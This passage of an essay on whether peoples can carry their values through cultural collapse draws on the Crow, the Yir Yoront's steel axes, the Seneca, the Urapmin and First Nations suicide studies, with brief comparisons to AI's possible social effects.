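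People still disagree about the Crow Act, which Yellowtail went back to Washington in 1919 to help write. According to the National Park Service's *Robert Yellowtail*, the act ensured that nobody could take Crow land without the tribe's consent. But Congress titled it *An Act To provide for the allotment of lands of the Crow Tribe* (1920), and allotment meant dividing the reservation into private holdings. Crow leaders accepted allotment as a compromise, hoping that land in private Crow hands would be harder for settlers to take.

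The historian Frederick Hoxie calls the act a victory. His book *Parading through History* (1995) argues that the Crow built a modern nation during the decades that Plenty Coups passed over. In Martha Foster's (1996) summary of the book, the Crow of the early nineteenth century were a loose alliance of independent bands with no tradition of central leadership. By the 1920s they had a tribal council that was becoming a place to defend their values and work out a common position. In 1935 they rejected the Indian Reorganization Act, which required tribes to adopt American-style governments to get certain federal funds. *1959 Act*, part of an online history of coal on the reservation, attributes the vote partly to worries about federal oversight. The Crow nation, as a political body, therefore largely formed in the period when, according to Plenty Coups, "nothing happened".

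Foster admires the book but finds it too cheerful. She objects that it passes quickly over poverty and disease, and that calling the Crow Act a victory leaves out the land the Crow lost. The book also follows a few powerful men and says little about ordinary Crow, especially women. The record supports her about the hardship. A Montana Historical Society timeline records that the federal government killed Crow and Northern Cheyenne horse herds in 1923, three years after the Crow Act. But people can suffer terribly and still act for reasons they understand.

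Lear doesn't deny that any of this took place, but he claims that it didn't count as a happening in the terms by which the Crow had lived. He has a good case as far as raids and coups are concerned. But in his own account, a warrior planted his stick to make rivals recognise a Crow boundary, and Plenty Coups and Yellowtail spent seven years making the United States Senate recognise one. They used legal argument instead of a coup stick, but their purpose was the same, and they needed no new concept to see why it mattered.

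This continuity is easy to miss if one thinks of a culture as something a people either has or has lost. A review of *The Sioux* in the London Review of Books argues that this assumption strips Indians of a future and turns them into "the past walking among us". Lear tries to avoid this with his idea of radical hope, but he comes closer to repeating it when he writes of lost concepts.

### "You have counted coups today"

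The Crow found new uses even for the concept of a coup. Tucker points out that *Radical Hope* itself ends with the Crow ceremony for returning warriors, which lapsed for a time but became relevant again when Crow men joined the US military in the First World War. In the Second World War, Joe Medicine Crow took a German soldier's rifle in a hand-to-hand fight, led a party under fire and drove off a herd of German officers' horses. When he recounted his deeds at home, the elders found that he had earned all four of the old war honours.

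They hardly had to stretch the concept, because he had faced armed enemies and taken horses from their camp, much as his grandfather had. Lear's claim that nothing could count as a coup once intertribal war had ended was too strong. Deeds in another war could count, even one fought in Europe against people who had never heard of coups.

The Crow stretched the concept much further in Chicago in 2020. Nina Sanders, a Crow artist and scholar, curated *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors*, an exhibition at the Field Museum and at the Neubauer Collegium, a research institute at the University of Chicago that Lear directed. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors goes beyond natural history* reports that the Field had never before let a member of the tribe on display curate such a show. It included 21 war shields that the museum had never exhibited, alongside beadwork, paintings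 and fashion by living Crow artists. According to Cultural Property News' *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors in Chicago*, Sanders wanted a "forward-thinking" portrait of her people, not another account of how their culture collapsed.

In the University of Notre Dame interview, Lear recalls watching Sanders "fight for a year" over how to design the exhibition, how to show it and who would get to do what. About seventy Crow people came to Chicago for a week to celebrate the opening. Dancers, drummers, elders and riders on horseback led a parade, which the Neubauer Collegium's *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors* dates to March 12, 2020. The parade ended with a Crow ceremony on the institute's lawn, where a tribal leader told Sanders, "You have counted coups today."

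Lear believed this was literally true. He says Plenty Coups could never have imagined that counting coups would come to include such a thing, and nobody in the warrior culture he was leaving had a way to think of it. But if Plenty Coups had lived to see the exhibition, it would have been clear to him. Lear says it took a century, but he watched the concept "being brought back to a new life".

He was not a neutral witness. He ran the institute that hosted part of the show, his University of Chicago CV (2025) lists him as co-editor of its book, and the story gives his own a satisfying ending. A hundred years also overstates the gap, given what Crow soldiers did in between. A tribal leader might have meant the remark as a compliment, the way people say a salesman "hit a home run" without thinking he played baseball.

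Several facts suggest it was more than a compliment. The leader spoke at a Crow ceremony, in front of people who knew what the words had meant, and the Crow had always left honours to public judgment. Others on the northern Plains had extended the word in a similar way. In *Recounting coup as the recirculation of Indigenous vitality* (2022), Joseph Gone, a scholar from the neighbouring Aaniiih people, writes of the "modern-day coups" of a leader who made the US government pay millions for land it had plundered. Sanders's deed also fits Lear's account of the purpose of a coup. She went into an institution that had long held Crow war shields and made it recognise the Crow's authority over their display. But she faced neither danger of death nor an enemy in the old sense, both of which a warrior of 1870 would probably have thought essential.

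The coopers' dining club could only make up a rule when a new case came along. The Crow leader could draw on the Crow's understanding of why coups mattered, which they had kept through their stories, ceremonies and military service. Because the concept was theirs, the Crow could extend it, but a museum official who told Sanders that she had counted coups would only have been paying her a compliment.

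Lear was right that a concept can lose its use while people still understand it. For perhaps thirty years after the mid-1880s, a young Crow man had almost no way to win the honours his grandfather was known for, however well he understood them. But Lear's story about Sanders is some of the best evidence that the Crow hadn't lost the concept itself. And no one in 1890 could have shown that they had lost its use for good. It seemed then that coups could return only if the herds and the warring tribes did. Neither returned, but the Crow found other deeds to count as coups.

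## Can a new tool alone undermine a people's values?

The Crow's way of life ended when the herds were gone and a government forbade them to fight. AI is more likely to reach people as something useful and welcome, so a closer comparison would be a gift that damaged a people's values. The standard example is the steel axe, which missionaries gave to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. In *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians* (1952), the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp argued that the axe was helping to bring down their entire culture.

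### What the stone axe did

The Yir Yoront lived by hunting, fishing and gathering near the mouth of the Coleman River. Sharp worked among them in the mid-1930s and spent thirteen months in the bush without seeing another white man. The Yir Yoront needed axes to build huts, make tools and get wild honey out of trees. Women used them most, because they had to cut enough wood to keep the family's fire burning day and night. But only adult men made axes, and only men owned them.

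A woman or child who wanted an axe had to ask a man for it and return it in good condition. Kinship determined whom to ask. A wife went to her husband, and an unmarried woman went to her older brother or father, but hardly ever to her mother's brother, with whom she had to be careful. Young men had to borrow axes too. A man could say "my axe", while a woman said "your axe" or "his axe". Spears and fire-making sticks also belonged to men, but women never borrowed those. Borrowing an axe reminded people who ranked above whom.

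Men also depended on one another for axes. Yir Yoront country has no suitable stone, and the quarries lay four hundred miles to the south. Axe heads came north through long chains of trading partners, and spears tipped with stingray barbs went south in exchange. A Yir Yoront man gave a dozen spears for one axe head, while a man 150 miles nearer the quarries might give a single spear. Partners treated each other as a kind of brother. They did most of their trading at dry-season gatherings, which drew hundreds of people for initiations and other ceremonies.

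The axe also had a place in religion. The Yir Yoront had about two dozen clans, each with its own totems, which were the animals, objects and activities that myth assigned to it. The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. Any man could make one for daily use, but only men of that clan could display it or mime its use in a ceremony. The Yir Yoront believed that ancestral beings had set up the world and that the present should reproduce what they did. This belief could outweigh obvious practical advantages. The Yir Yoront held on to logs to swim across inlets full of crocodiles and sharks, although they knew that people 45 miles north had bark canoes and that the materials grew in Yir Yoront country. They said they had no canoes because their ancestors had not had them.

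### What the steel axe changed

In 1915 Anglican missionaries opened a station three days' walk south of the heart of Yir Yoront country. They sold steel axes, traded them for odd jobs, and gave them to anyone who came to their Christmas parties. A steel axe did some jobs better and broke less often than a stone one, but the Yir Yoront put it to few new uses. Sharp says they used any time it saved to sleep.

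The social effects came from who received the axes. Missionaries gave them to women, young men and even boys, and a woman who had one called it "my" axe. Older men tended to avoid the mission because they remembered how harshly white men had behaved, so an old man might have only a stone axe and have to borrow a steel one from his wife or son. Sharp calls the result a "revolutionary confusion of sex, age, and kinship roles". Women and boys readily accepted their new freedom, though Sharp thought it left them insecure too.

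Trade weakened for much the same reason. A man who could get an axe at the mission needed his partner in the south less, and the gatherings became less exciting as people had less to trade. Men also came to depend on people whose behaviour they couldn't predict. A man had relied on his own skill and a partner he knew to get a stone axe, but he had to impress a missionary or be lucky to get a steel one.

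None of this required anyone to dislike the new axe. Older men owed part of their standing to others having to come to them for axes, and a second source ended that dependence. The coopers' factory freed the brewers from the guild in the same way.

### Sharp's prediction

Sharp thought the worst damage would be to belief. He first made the argument in his 1937 doctoral dissertation, and *Of acts and axes*, by the anthropologist John Taylor (1984), sets it out before testing it. In Sharp's view, totems, social groups and the physical world formed a single system in which each part supported the others. The system could absorb small changes, but it was "dangerously brittle", and a few severe shocks would make all of it collapse.

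The steel axe challenged the Yir Yoront's myths because nobody could say which clan it belonged to. The Yir Yoront had assigned white men and their goods to the Corpse clan, whose totems included ghosts, since ghosts were white and white men had brought death. But axes belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, and no myth settled where a steel one should go. Sharp expected such puzzles to pile up until people suspected that the myths were wrong. He wrote that the axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted that the ancestral past would no longer guarantee the present, and that the Yir Yoront might react with aggression, apathy or "some more realistic approach", which a sympathetic missionary could encourage.

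He thought he had seen the next stage farther south, on cattle stations and at the edges of frontier towns. Aboriginal people there had given up their totemic beliefs, and he describes them as beyond anyone's power to help or harm.

Other writers soon treated the prediction as something that had already happened. In 1959 the anthropologist Alfred Métraux, in *The Revolution of the Ax*, reported that the Yir Yoront were declining and their totemic system was in decay. He acknowledged that the axe was not the only cause, but also listed them among peoples who had adopted it "unaccompanied by any other contacts". Sharp, by contrast, had called the axe "only one of many changes occurring at the same time" and said that nobody could isolate its effects.

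### What Taylor found

Taylor did his fieldwork between 1968 and 1975 at Edward River, a settlement that missionaries and local people had founded on the same reserve in 1938, three years after Sharp left. *Goods and Gods*, Taylor's later article, recounts that by 1967 the church had baptised some 270 people in a community of about 280. Attendance fell sharply after the state government took over and a manager announced that nobody had to go to church. Taylor found the totemic beliefs still in place. Young and old could name their main totems without hesitation, and in the bush people took care around places of ancestral power.

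They had also added the newcomers to their myths. In one story, two brothers take revenge on their neighbours by setting fire to a huge grass hut full of sleeping people. In the version Taylor recorded, those who jumped out first, before they were burnt, became white people, and those who were charred became Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders. In another story, God tries to teach the old people to read, but they find pencils too hard, so they hand back his books and guns and keep their spears. Many people identified God with Poonchr, the water rat, a creator who lived in the sky. Taylor had no earlier versions to compare, so he assumed that any European elements were recent additions, which seems safe.

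Most foreign things never got a myth, and nobody minded, because people supposed that Europeans had their own stories to account for them. When Taylor asked where the story place for feral pigs was, a man replied that there must be one somewhere and a white man probably had it. In 1971 a friend from Edward River visited Taylor in Brisbane and wondered whether the tall buildings came "from story". Taylor assured him that people had built them. They then drove over an enormous steel bridge, and the friend asked its name. It was the Story Bridge, named after a Queenslander, J. D. Story. The friend looked up at the girders, decided that the bridge must have grown like a mangrove, and enjoyed the rest of the city untroubled.

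Taylor concluded that Sharp was wrong because Sharp had overestimated how much the totems had to cover. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems for one clan of about forty people. If the other 25 clans had as many, the total would have passed 5,000. A system that large would classify nearly everything in the world, so a new kind of axe with no place in it would be a problem. Taylor could not find lists nearly as long. He thinks totems were mainly labels for mythical events at particular places, and that they justified each clan's claim to its land, so the system could leave an axe unclassified. He admits that he never collected a new list from the clan Sharp had used, so this part of the dispute remains open.

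The people of Edward River could also change a rule before it stopped working. A child had once belonged to the clan on whose land its parents found its spirit. Once everyone lived in the settlement, that rule would have put nearly every child in the clan that owned the site, and clan membership would soon have stopped distinguishing people. Parents began to say instead that a child took its father's clan. They said the child's spirit came to the settlement from the father's country, though they disagreed about how.

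### What ended

Some practices did stop. Before the settlement, people had performed rites at special sites to make food species multiply, but by the 1960s nobody did. The store never ran out of flour, and the bush seemed full of game for anyone who felt like hunting. When feral pigs threatened to root up some of the sites, their owners were unconcerned.

Initiation ended differently. The first mission superintendent had encouraged it and sometimes sent the participants rations and tobacco. The last ceremony took place in 1951 according to the thesis, or 1946 according to the later article. Taylor found no obvious reason why initiation stopped. Men regretted its end, and somebody occasionally suggested a shorter version. But even that would have taken much of the workforce away for a week, and the men assumed no manager would agree.

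Initiation was therefore like the coopers' closed workshop, which a decision could reopen. The food rites had lost their purpose because of a welcome gift of flour, just as the guild's ranks lost theirs after the factory. The flour ended the rites, but the beliefs behind them remained. People still thought that certain places had power over the weather, and one man showed Taylor how to make a storm by wringing soapy water into a pool.

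Taylor reports that when he arrived, "men still owned the axes and women had to borrow them". He gives no count, and a single remark can't show that nothing had changed since the 1930s. But his other evidence also suggests that residents kept their old ideas about rank. The government wanted residents to run the settlement eventually, so it appointed some of them to positions over the others. People took orders from white staff but resisted taking them from a neighbour whom kinship did not place above them. Sharp had seen the same thing when a white boss put an Aboriginal man in charge of a gang digging post holes. Half the gang worked, and the other half, who outranked him, slept. In Taylor's view, the residents made outside managers permanently necessary by holding on to their own idea of authority.

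Rank could survive the steel axe because it had never depended on axes alone. According to Taylor, before the settlement the stewards of land, the relatives who arranged betrothals and the leaders of clan ritual all had some authority over others. A woman with her own axe had one less reason to defer to an older man, but the other reasons remained.

Taylor's findings have two limits. First, he did not test the prediction on the community where most Yir Yoront lived. Most of them had moved to Kowanyama, the older mission to the south, while the people of Edward River were largely their neighbours the Thaayorre. Sharp had studied the Thaayorre as well, and Taylor argues that the prediction applied equally to them. Second, a people's beliefs can survive without the people doing well. In his article, which draws on a return visit in 1988, Taylor describes widespread alcohol abuse, fights that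 fairly often ended in killing, and neglect of children and the old, and he writes that tradition clearly had no remedy for these problems.

### Axes, guns and land

Missionaries supplied the axes, but other white people had come with guns. In 1864 a party of cattle drovers killed about thirty people near the Mitchell River. After about 1900, cattlemen raided the area to abduct workers, and one party shot a number of Yir Yoront men and women. Queensland law let officials move Aboriginal people to reserves, control their employment and forbid their customs. Any of this could make a people anxious about the future, even without a puzzle about totems.

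Sharp's comparison with the peoples to the south also weakens his case against the axe. The southerners had steel axes, as did the Yir Yoront and the Thaayorre. But the southerners lived among cattle stations, whose owners had been taking up land around the lower Mitchell since the 1880s. The Yir Yoront and the Thaayorre had a reserve closed to settlers, and the mission kept out guns, liquor and the worst epidemics. Taylor found the traditional system of land ownership "fully intact" beyond the immediate area of Edward River. If totems mainly served to justify claims to land, that would explain why they lasted where people kept their land. The comparison is rough, since the southern peoples differed in other ways, but it makes dispossession a more likely cause of collapse than tools.

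A cleaner test of the axe by itself comes from eastern Bolivia, where the ethnographer Allan Holmberg gave axes to the Siriono, who had no stone tools. According to Métraux, they could soon gather as much wild honey as they liked, so they brewed more mead and drank more often. Those without axes insulted and even beat those who had them, and the band split. Yet within a year the owners had more crops than they could eat and were trading them for game. The Tupari of Brazil told another ethnographer that axes had improved relations among them because nobody went hungry any more. So an axe can split a group without any conquest, but it can also improve relations, depending on who gets one and what people had needed from each other before.

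On Cape York the axe may have affected people mostly indirectly. Taylor thinks the large ceremonies were already declining before 1938, probably because missions and cattle stations drew people away. Even those who refused to live there went to visit relatives and to get metal tools and tobacco. A ceremony that needs many clans can fail when enough people are elsewhere, even if everyone still values it. Taylor thinks the anxiety that Sharp observed was a temporary worry about how to secure a regular supply of European goods. In his account, people solved that problem by inviting the missionaries to settle among them, which changed their lives far more than the axes had.

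AI could end dependence between people in the way the mission's axes did. A young lawyer who can ask an AI her questions has less reason to ask an older colleague, and she may welcome the change. She may respect experience as much as ever, but her colleague has fewer chances to help. Both would also come to rely on whoever supplies the AI, just as Yir Yoront men, who could make their own stone axes, came to rely on missionaries for steel ones.

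The case is a weaker guide to how far AI could undermine a people's values. An axe replaces one kind of help, while an AI system might give legal and medical advice, teach children, keep people company and change paid work, so it could remove many of a value's supports at once. The Edward River people never faced so broad a change. Their marriage system in the 1980s worked much as it had in Sharp's day, however many axes the mission handed out.

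## What has helped peoples carry their values through collapse?

The people of Edward River kept their land, their marriage system and most of their beliefs. Other peoples lost far more, and some early observers thought that losses on that scale could kill. W. H. R. Rivers was a British doctor and anthropologist who had treated soldiers for shell shock during the First World War. In *The Psychological Factor* (1922), he argued that the islanders of Melanesia, in the southwest Pacific, were dying out largely because Europeans had taken away their interest in life.

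### The ban on head-hunting

His main case was Eddystone, now called Simbo, in the Solomon Islands, where the British had stopped the islanders from raiding their neighbours for heads. A raid took only a few weeks, and the fighting often only a few hours, but people spent months or years preparing. They built new canoes, held rites and feasts while they built them, and grew food and raised pigs for the feasts. They needed the heads to offer to their ancestors' ghosts when they built a chief's house, made a new canoe or buried a chief. By ending the killing, the ban also removed the reason for a good deal of carpentry, gardening and worship, much as the end of intertribal war did among the Crow.

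Rivers supported his argument with family trees that covered almost the whole island of Eddystone. In the oldest of three generations, 207 marriages produced 447 children, and 19.4 percent of couples were childless. In the next, 295 marriages produced only 379 children, and 46.1 percent of couples were childless. In the youngest, 52.7 percent were childless, though some of those couples would still have children. The usual explanations didn't seem to apply, because Eddystone had no record of a very severe epidemic, had never had a white missionary and had almost no alcohol. Rivers concluded that people were deliberately preventing births. He reported that Melanesians asked why they should bring up children "only to work for the white man".

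He thought the Melanesian communities still thriving were those that had kept Europeans out and those that had taken up Christianity enthusiastically, which gave them a new interest in place of the old one. He also thought that officials who understood head-hunting could have preserved most of what it did for people. The islanders might have offered their ancestors pigs' heads instead of human ones, and kept building canoes for races.

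Later research has cast doubt on the theory. *Population Decline in Island Melanesia* (2020) calls Rivers's evidence for it weak and blames sexually transmitted infections, above all gonorrhoea, which caused miscarriages, stillbirths and sterility. Rivers knew that venereal disease had reached Eddystone but thought it had done little harm. The University of Cambridge's *Rivers beyond regeneration* notes the irony that a doctor almost completely overlooked disease, and suggests that his work with traumatised soldiers had changed how he saw the islanders.

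Rivers's own figures also weaken his argument. Childlessness rose most between the first and second generations, and many couples in the second must have married before the British suppressed head-hunting around 1900, so the ban can't explain a rise that began before it. For the Christian communities, he had only a handful of family trees from other islands, and converts may simply have caught fewer infections if they followed the missionaries' rules about sex.

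Rivers showed how much of a people's life can depend on one practice. But he had no good evidence that losing that practice makes them die out, so a people that loses one may have decades to work out what to do next.

### Handsome Lake and the Seneca

The American anthropologist Anthony Wallace studied how peoples carry their values through collapse. In 1956 he introduced the term "revitalization movement" for a deliberate, organised effort by members of a society "to construct a more satisfying culture", as quoted in FoAM's *Revitalization Movements*. Stephen Glazier, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, lists the five stages of Wallace's model: a steady state, a period of individual stress, a period of cultural distortion, the revitalization itself, and a new steady state. Wallace's fullest example is the Seneca, an Iroquois people in what is now western New York, whom he described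 in *The Death and Rebirth of the Seneca* (1970).

In a steady state, most people can meet their needs in ways their culture approves of. Seneca women farmed and controlled the harvest, while men hunted, fought and negotiated with other nations. In the period of individual stress, these ways stop working for more and more people. Most of the Seneca sided with the British in the American Revolution, and in 1779 an American army burned their towns and crops. By 1797 they had signed away nearly all their land. Men had little left to hunt, nobody to fight and not much to bargain with.

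In the period of cultural distortion, people cope in piecemeal ways that make matters worse for everyone. On the new reservations, the Seneca drank heavily, quarrelled and accused one another of witchcraft.

Revitalization starts when somebody, often in a vision, rearranges familiar ideas into a new pattern. Wallace called this "mazeway reformulation". A mazeway is a person's mental picture of the self, society and the world, and of how to get by in it. In June 1799 Handsome Lake, a half-brother of the Seneca chief Cornplanter, collapsed after a long illness brought on by drink, and his family thought he had died. When he came round, he said messengers from the Creator had told him that the Seneca must give up whiskey, witchcraft and love magic. More visions followed, and he preached what he learned from them until he died in 1815.

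According to Wallace, the prophet next has to communicate the new code and organise converts, then adapt the code as people resist parts of it. If enough people accept it, they change how they live, the excitement settles into routine, and the society reaches a new steady state. Handsome Lake's followers later gave his teaching a fixed form, which speakers still recite in Iroquois longhouses.

The Seneca kept many of their traditions. Handsome Lake opposed further sales of land and upheld the yearly ceremonies, including the midwinter and green corn festivals. He wanted people to stop drinking, and Quaker visitors soon reported that his community almost had. He also wanted to abolish the medicine societies, whose members healed the sick with masks and songs, but people refused to give them up.

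Handsome Lake mainly redefined men's work. Men who hoed corn risked ridicule because farming was for women. He told men to farm, and Quakers who had arrived in 1798 taught them to use a plough. By the Quakers' account, the Seneca tested this advice by ploughing parts of a large field, having women hoe the strips in between in the old way, and planting all of it with corn. The ploughed parts produced a better harvest.

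Anyone who had carefully recorded Seneca values in 1798 would have written that field work was beneath a man. This would have been accurate, but out of date within a few years. A man was still expected to help provide for his household, as he had once done by hunting, but farming now counted as a way to do so.

This did harm. Handsome Lake and his followers accused people of witchcraft, and several of the accused were killed. He also put the bond between husband and wife ahead of the one between mother and daughter, which had been the basis of much of Seneca women's power. The University of Idaho's *Culture Contact and Revitalization Movements* notes that such movements try to preserve some of a people's sovereignty, but that their members may change their core values so much that they in effect create a new society. A Seneca grandmother in 1810 might have disagreed with Handsome Lake about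 whether their people had kept their values or given some up to survive.

Wallace's model describes how such movements unfold better than it explains why some succeed. He also counted the Ghost Dance as a revitalization movement, and he suggested that all organised religions may have begun as one. The model fits so many cases that a people couldn't use it to decide which prophet to follow. Like Plenty Coups, Handsome Lake accepted that the old life was over and gave people practical work to do. But the Seneca also had some land left, and neighbours who supplied tools and teaching without insisting on conversion. With so few cases to compare, nobody can say which of these factors mattered most.

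### New goods for old ends

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins thought that peoples often need no prophet. In *The Economics of Develop-Man in the Pacific* (1992), he argued that people who get foreign goods and money first use them to do what they already valued on a larger scale. They want "not to become just like us but more like themselves". His title plays on how "development" sounds in Melanesian pidgin, and he took it to mean the development of people by their own standards.

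In the New Guinea highlands, men gain status by giving away pigs and valuables at public ceremonies. From the 1930s, Australian prospectors and officials flew in huge numbers of pearl shells to pay for food and labour. The highlanders used the shells in their exchanges, which allowed more men to take part.

On this view, Sharp was wrong to assume that a foreign tool such as the steel axe brings foreign purposes with it. But having more pearl shells helps only people who still want to give them away. Sahlins recognised that people can lose this desire, and argued that they turn to foreign ends after an experience of humiliation, when they come to see their own way of life as contemptible.

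Joel Robbins, in *Becoming Sinners* (2004), applied this idea to the Urapmin, a group of about 390 people in the mountains of western Papua New Guinea, with whom he lived in the early 1990s. The Urapmin had once been important in the ritual life of their region, but they became marginal under colonial rule. No Western missionary ever settled among them, and they sent their young people away to study with Baptists. In 1977 almost everyone converted during a revival. They removed their ancestors' bones from the cult houses and dropped the taboos on who could eat which foods.

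The Urapmin had chosen all this themselves, and it made them miserable in a new way. In their older morality, a good person balanced wilfulness against respect for the rules and for other people's claims. Starting a garden, arranging a marriage or founding a village meant pushing others a little, and a leader was a man who could do this without going too far. Their new religion condemned wilfulness and anger altogether and made each person answer to God alone. One man told Robbins that his wife couldn't break off a piece of her belief and give it to him.

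But the Urapmin still lived in villages, married each other and grew their own food, and this way of life led them to do something they now considered a sin almost every week. They confessed often and held dances at which, they believed, the Holy Spirit possessed some of the dancers and threw out their sins. They sinned again when they returned to daily life.

Unlike peoples who lose their concepts, the Urapmin could still use their old ones, and had to, but they judged themselves by a Christian standard that condemned the results. Someone who wanted to serve Urapmin values would have to decide which ones. The Urapmin would have told him to serve the Christian ones, but doing so would have left them with very little to eat.

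The Urapmin's trouble may be less unusual than it looks, since Christians in many places fall short of what they believe, confess it and carry on. The Urapmin had also been Christians for only about fifteen years when Robbins lived with them, less time than the Seneca took to settle on a fixed version of Handsome Lake's teaching. Still, Rivers had expected an enthusiastic conversion to restore a people's interest in life, but the Urapmin's intense interest in their own lives tormented them.

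### Suicide and community control in British Columbia

Single cases like these can't show what usually helps. To learn that, researchers need to compare many communities that suffered similar losses but responded differently. The psychologists Chandler and Lalonde did this in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada’s First Nations* (1998), using British Columbia's 196 First Nations communities, or bands, which had all lived under a government that tried to break up their cultures.

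Their theory began with interviews of individual adolescents, some of them in a psychiatric hospital. Michael Chandler and his colleagues asked them to explain why they were still the same person despite how they had changed, and asked the same about Ebenezer Scrooge and Jean Valjean, using comic-book versions. Nearly all the young people could give some reason, even if it was only that their fingerprints were the same, but about 85 percent of those who were actively suicidal could give none. Chandler and Lalonde proposed that people normally take care of themselves because they expect to be the person who lives their future, and that some lose this expectation. They thought a community that had lost its connection with its own past and future would put its young people at greater risk.

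From 1987 to 1992, coroners recorded 97 suicides among the bands' 17,902 people aged 15 to 24, or 108.4 per 100,000 a year. The rate for everyone of that age in the province was 24.0. Chandler and Lalonde then checked each band for six markers of what they called cultural continuity, using government records because no direct measure existed. The table gives the yearly youth suicide rate per 100,000 in bands with and without each marker.

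| Marker | Bands with it | Bands without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early action to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| A building for cultural activities | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Bands with none of the markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides. A statistical test showed a clear downward trend in the rate as the number of markers rose.

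All these rates are probably about a fifth too high, because they were calculated over five years and the records seem to cover six. This doesn't affect the comparisons. A bigger problem is that some of the rates depend on very few deaths. Only 2,201 young people lived in self-governing communities, so a rate of 18.2 means about two deaths. At the rate found elsewhere, there would have been about thirteen. That difference is striking, but one bad year could have removed much of it. The bands with all six markers were a subset of these communities.

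Chandler and Lalonde also emphasized that 111 bands had no youth suicides. About 120 bands would have none if 97 deaths fell at random on 196 bands of equal size, so the suicide-free bands are not in themselves evidence that some communities know how to prevent suicide. The trend across the markers is much better evidence that communities differ by more than chance.

The trend appeared again when Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*, extended the work to the years 1993 to 2000 and included adults. They added two markers, a band council with a majority of women and local control of child and family services. Each of the eight markers was associated with lower suicide rates, and bands that had all eight had no suicides. Poverty explained little of the difference between bands. An index of income sources, crowding, employment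 and education had a correlation of only 0.11 with suicide, too weak to distinguish from chance.

None of this shows that the markers prevent suicide. A community in deep distress would struggle to pursue a land claim for twenty years or run a school, so low suicide rates may make local control easier to achieve. Or something earlier, such as how many children the state took away, might explain both. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledged in 1998 that some unknown third factor might be responsible. Rates for whole bands also can't show that the young people who died were the ones most cut off from their culture. And the second study looked at the same bands, so any hidden causes would have affected its results too.

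### Local control or culture?

It is also unclear what the markers measure. Owning a fire engine, for example, is not a Salish or Haida tradition. Loggie (2025), in *Inuktut Vitality as a Protective Factor of Suicide Risk among Nunavut Inuit*, reports the psychologist Darcy Hallett's view that "local control" would be a better name for the markers than cultural continuity. If so, a people might do well even as its concepts change a good deal, provided that its own members decide how they change.

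Language is a more direct sign that people are keeping up a culture. Loggie describes a study of 152 British Columbia bands by Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde (2007). The 16 bands where more than half the members said they could hold a conversation in their Indigenous language had one youth suicide in six years, while the other 136 had 84. The yearly rates were 13.0 and 96.6 per 100,000. The gap remained when the researchers compared bands with the same number of the original markers, so language seems to add something beyond local control. But again, the low rate depends on a single death.

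Other studies have found similar but less dramatic results. Among 31 First Nations in Alberta, Oster and colleagues (2014) found less diabetes where more people knew their language, even after adjusting for social and economic differences. Whalen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 130 publications on Indigenous languages and health, in which about 62 percent of the results were favourable and about 21 percent were negative or mixed. In Gray and Cote's (2019) survey of 250 Anishinaabe adults, those whose families had been through residential schools were 31 percent more likely to report good mental health if they felt strongly connected to their culture. This survey has the advantage of measuring individuals rather than whole bands, but people who feel well may also find it easier to feel connected.

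Loggie's own study is a stricter test because it follows change over time. It compares changes in the use of Inuktut, the Inuit language, between 2001 and 2016 with changes in suicide rates between 1999 and 2014 in the Inuit communities of Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic. Where more people began using Inuktut as their main language at home, suicide rates tended to fall, after controlling for income, education and employment. The effect was modest. Comparing each community with its own past rules out many fixed differences between places as explanations, such as remoteness, but something else that changed at the same time could still explain the result.

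Nunavut also shows that keeping a language is not enough, since people can still lose much of what they used it to do. Inuktut is comparatively strong there, yet suicide rates in Canada's Inuit communities are more than ten times the national average. Suicide was rare among the Inuit before the 1970s. It rose within a generation of officials moving families off the land and sending their children to schools that taught in English. Many of the children came home unable to talk to their elders or to hunt.

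### Help from outside

In his review of Lear for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Charles Taylor concluded from the Crow's experience that a programme imposed from outside can help only if it supports a project the group itself has taken up. He thought governments usually fail to break the cycle of apathy and despair because they don't imagine the lives of the people they mean to help. He offered no data on such programmes. His main parallel was democracy, which he said takes root only where people can build it from what their culture already contains, as they did in India.

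The Seneca fit his claim well. The Quakers brought ploughs and lessons, but Handsome Lake made it respectable for a man to use them. Rivers had reached a similar view, though he was wrong about why people were childless. He insisted that any substitute for head-hunting should grow out of the islanders' own institutions and have their consent.

The British Columbia studies also fit Taylor's claim, but they compare communities, not programmes. Chandler and Lalonde go beyond their data in recommending that bands with few suicides share what they know with other bands, replacing advice from experts in Ottawa. They concede that people in the bands with few suicides may not be able to say what they are doing right. To test Taylor's claim directly, researchers would have to compare similar programmes that differed in whether the community had wanted them and who ran them.

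His "only" is too strong in any case. If gonorrhoea caused the childlessness on Simbo, antibiotics would have helped couples there more than canoe races, whether or not the treatment supported anybody's project or the doctor knew what her patients valued. The claim is more plausible for the kind of trouble Taylor had in mind, in which people no longer know what would count as living well. The Quakers, for example, could not have decided for the Seneca what made a good man.

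A people's own project can still go badly, as the Urapmin found, and Taylor doesn't claim otherwise. Advice such as "find a novel solution from within your own traditions" would have ruled out adopting the plough, and Taylor considers it empty. He thinks there is no general method for recovering from the near-death of a culture.

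## Is it always bad to lose a concept a society lived by?

The British ban on head-hunting took away one of the Simbo islanders' reasons for building canoes and raising pigs, but it also made their neighbours safer. People can organise much of their lives around a concept and still be better off without it, or at least without some of what it requires of them. British gentlemen killed one another over honour until the 1840s, and Chinese mothers crippled their daughters for it into the twentieth century. Hardly anyone wants either practice back. But some philosophers think that a society can lose a moral concept without noticing. If they are right, the fact that nobody misses a concept does little to show that society is better off without it.

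### Honour and dignity

The sociologist Peter Berger opened his essay "On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor" (1970) by remarking that honour "occupies about the same place in contemporary usage as chastity". People don't much admire someone who claims to have it, and they are more likely to laugh at someone who says he has lost it than to pity him. Berger pointed to American law, which offers little help to a person who has been insulted but not otherwise harmed, even though a man of honour would have considered the insult itself the harm.

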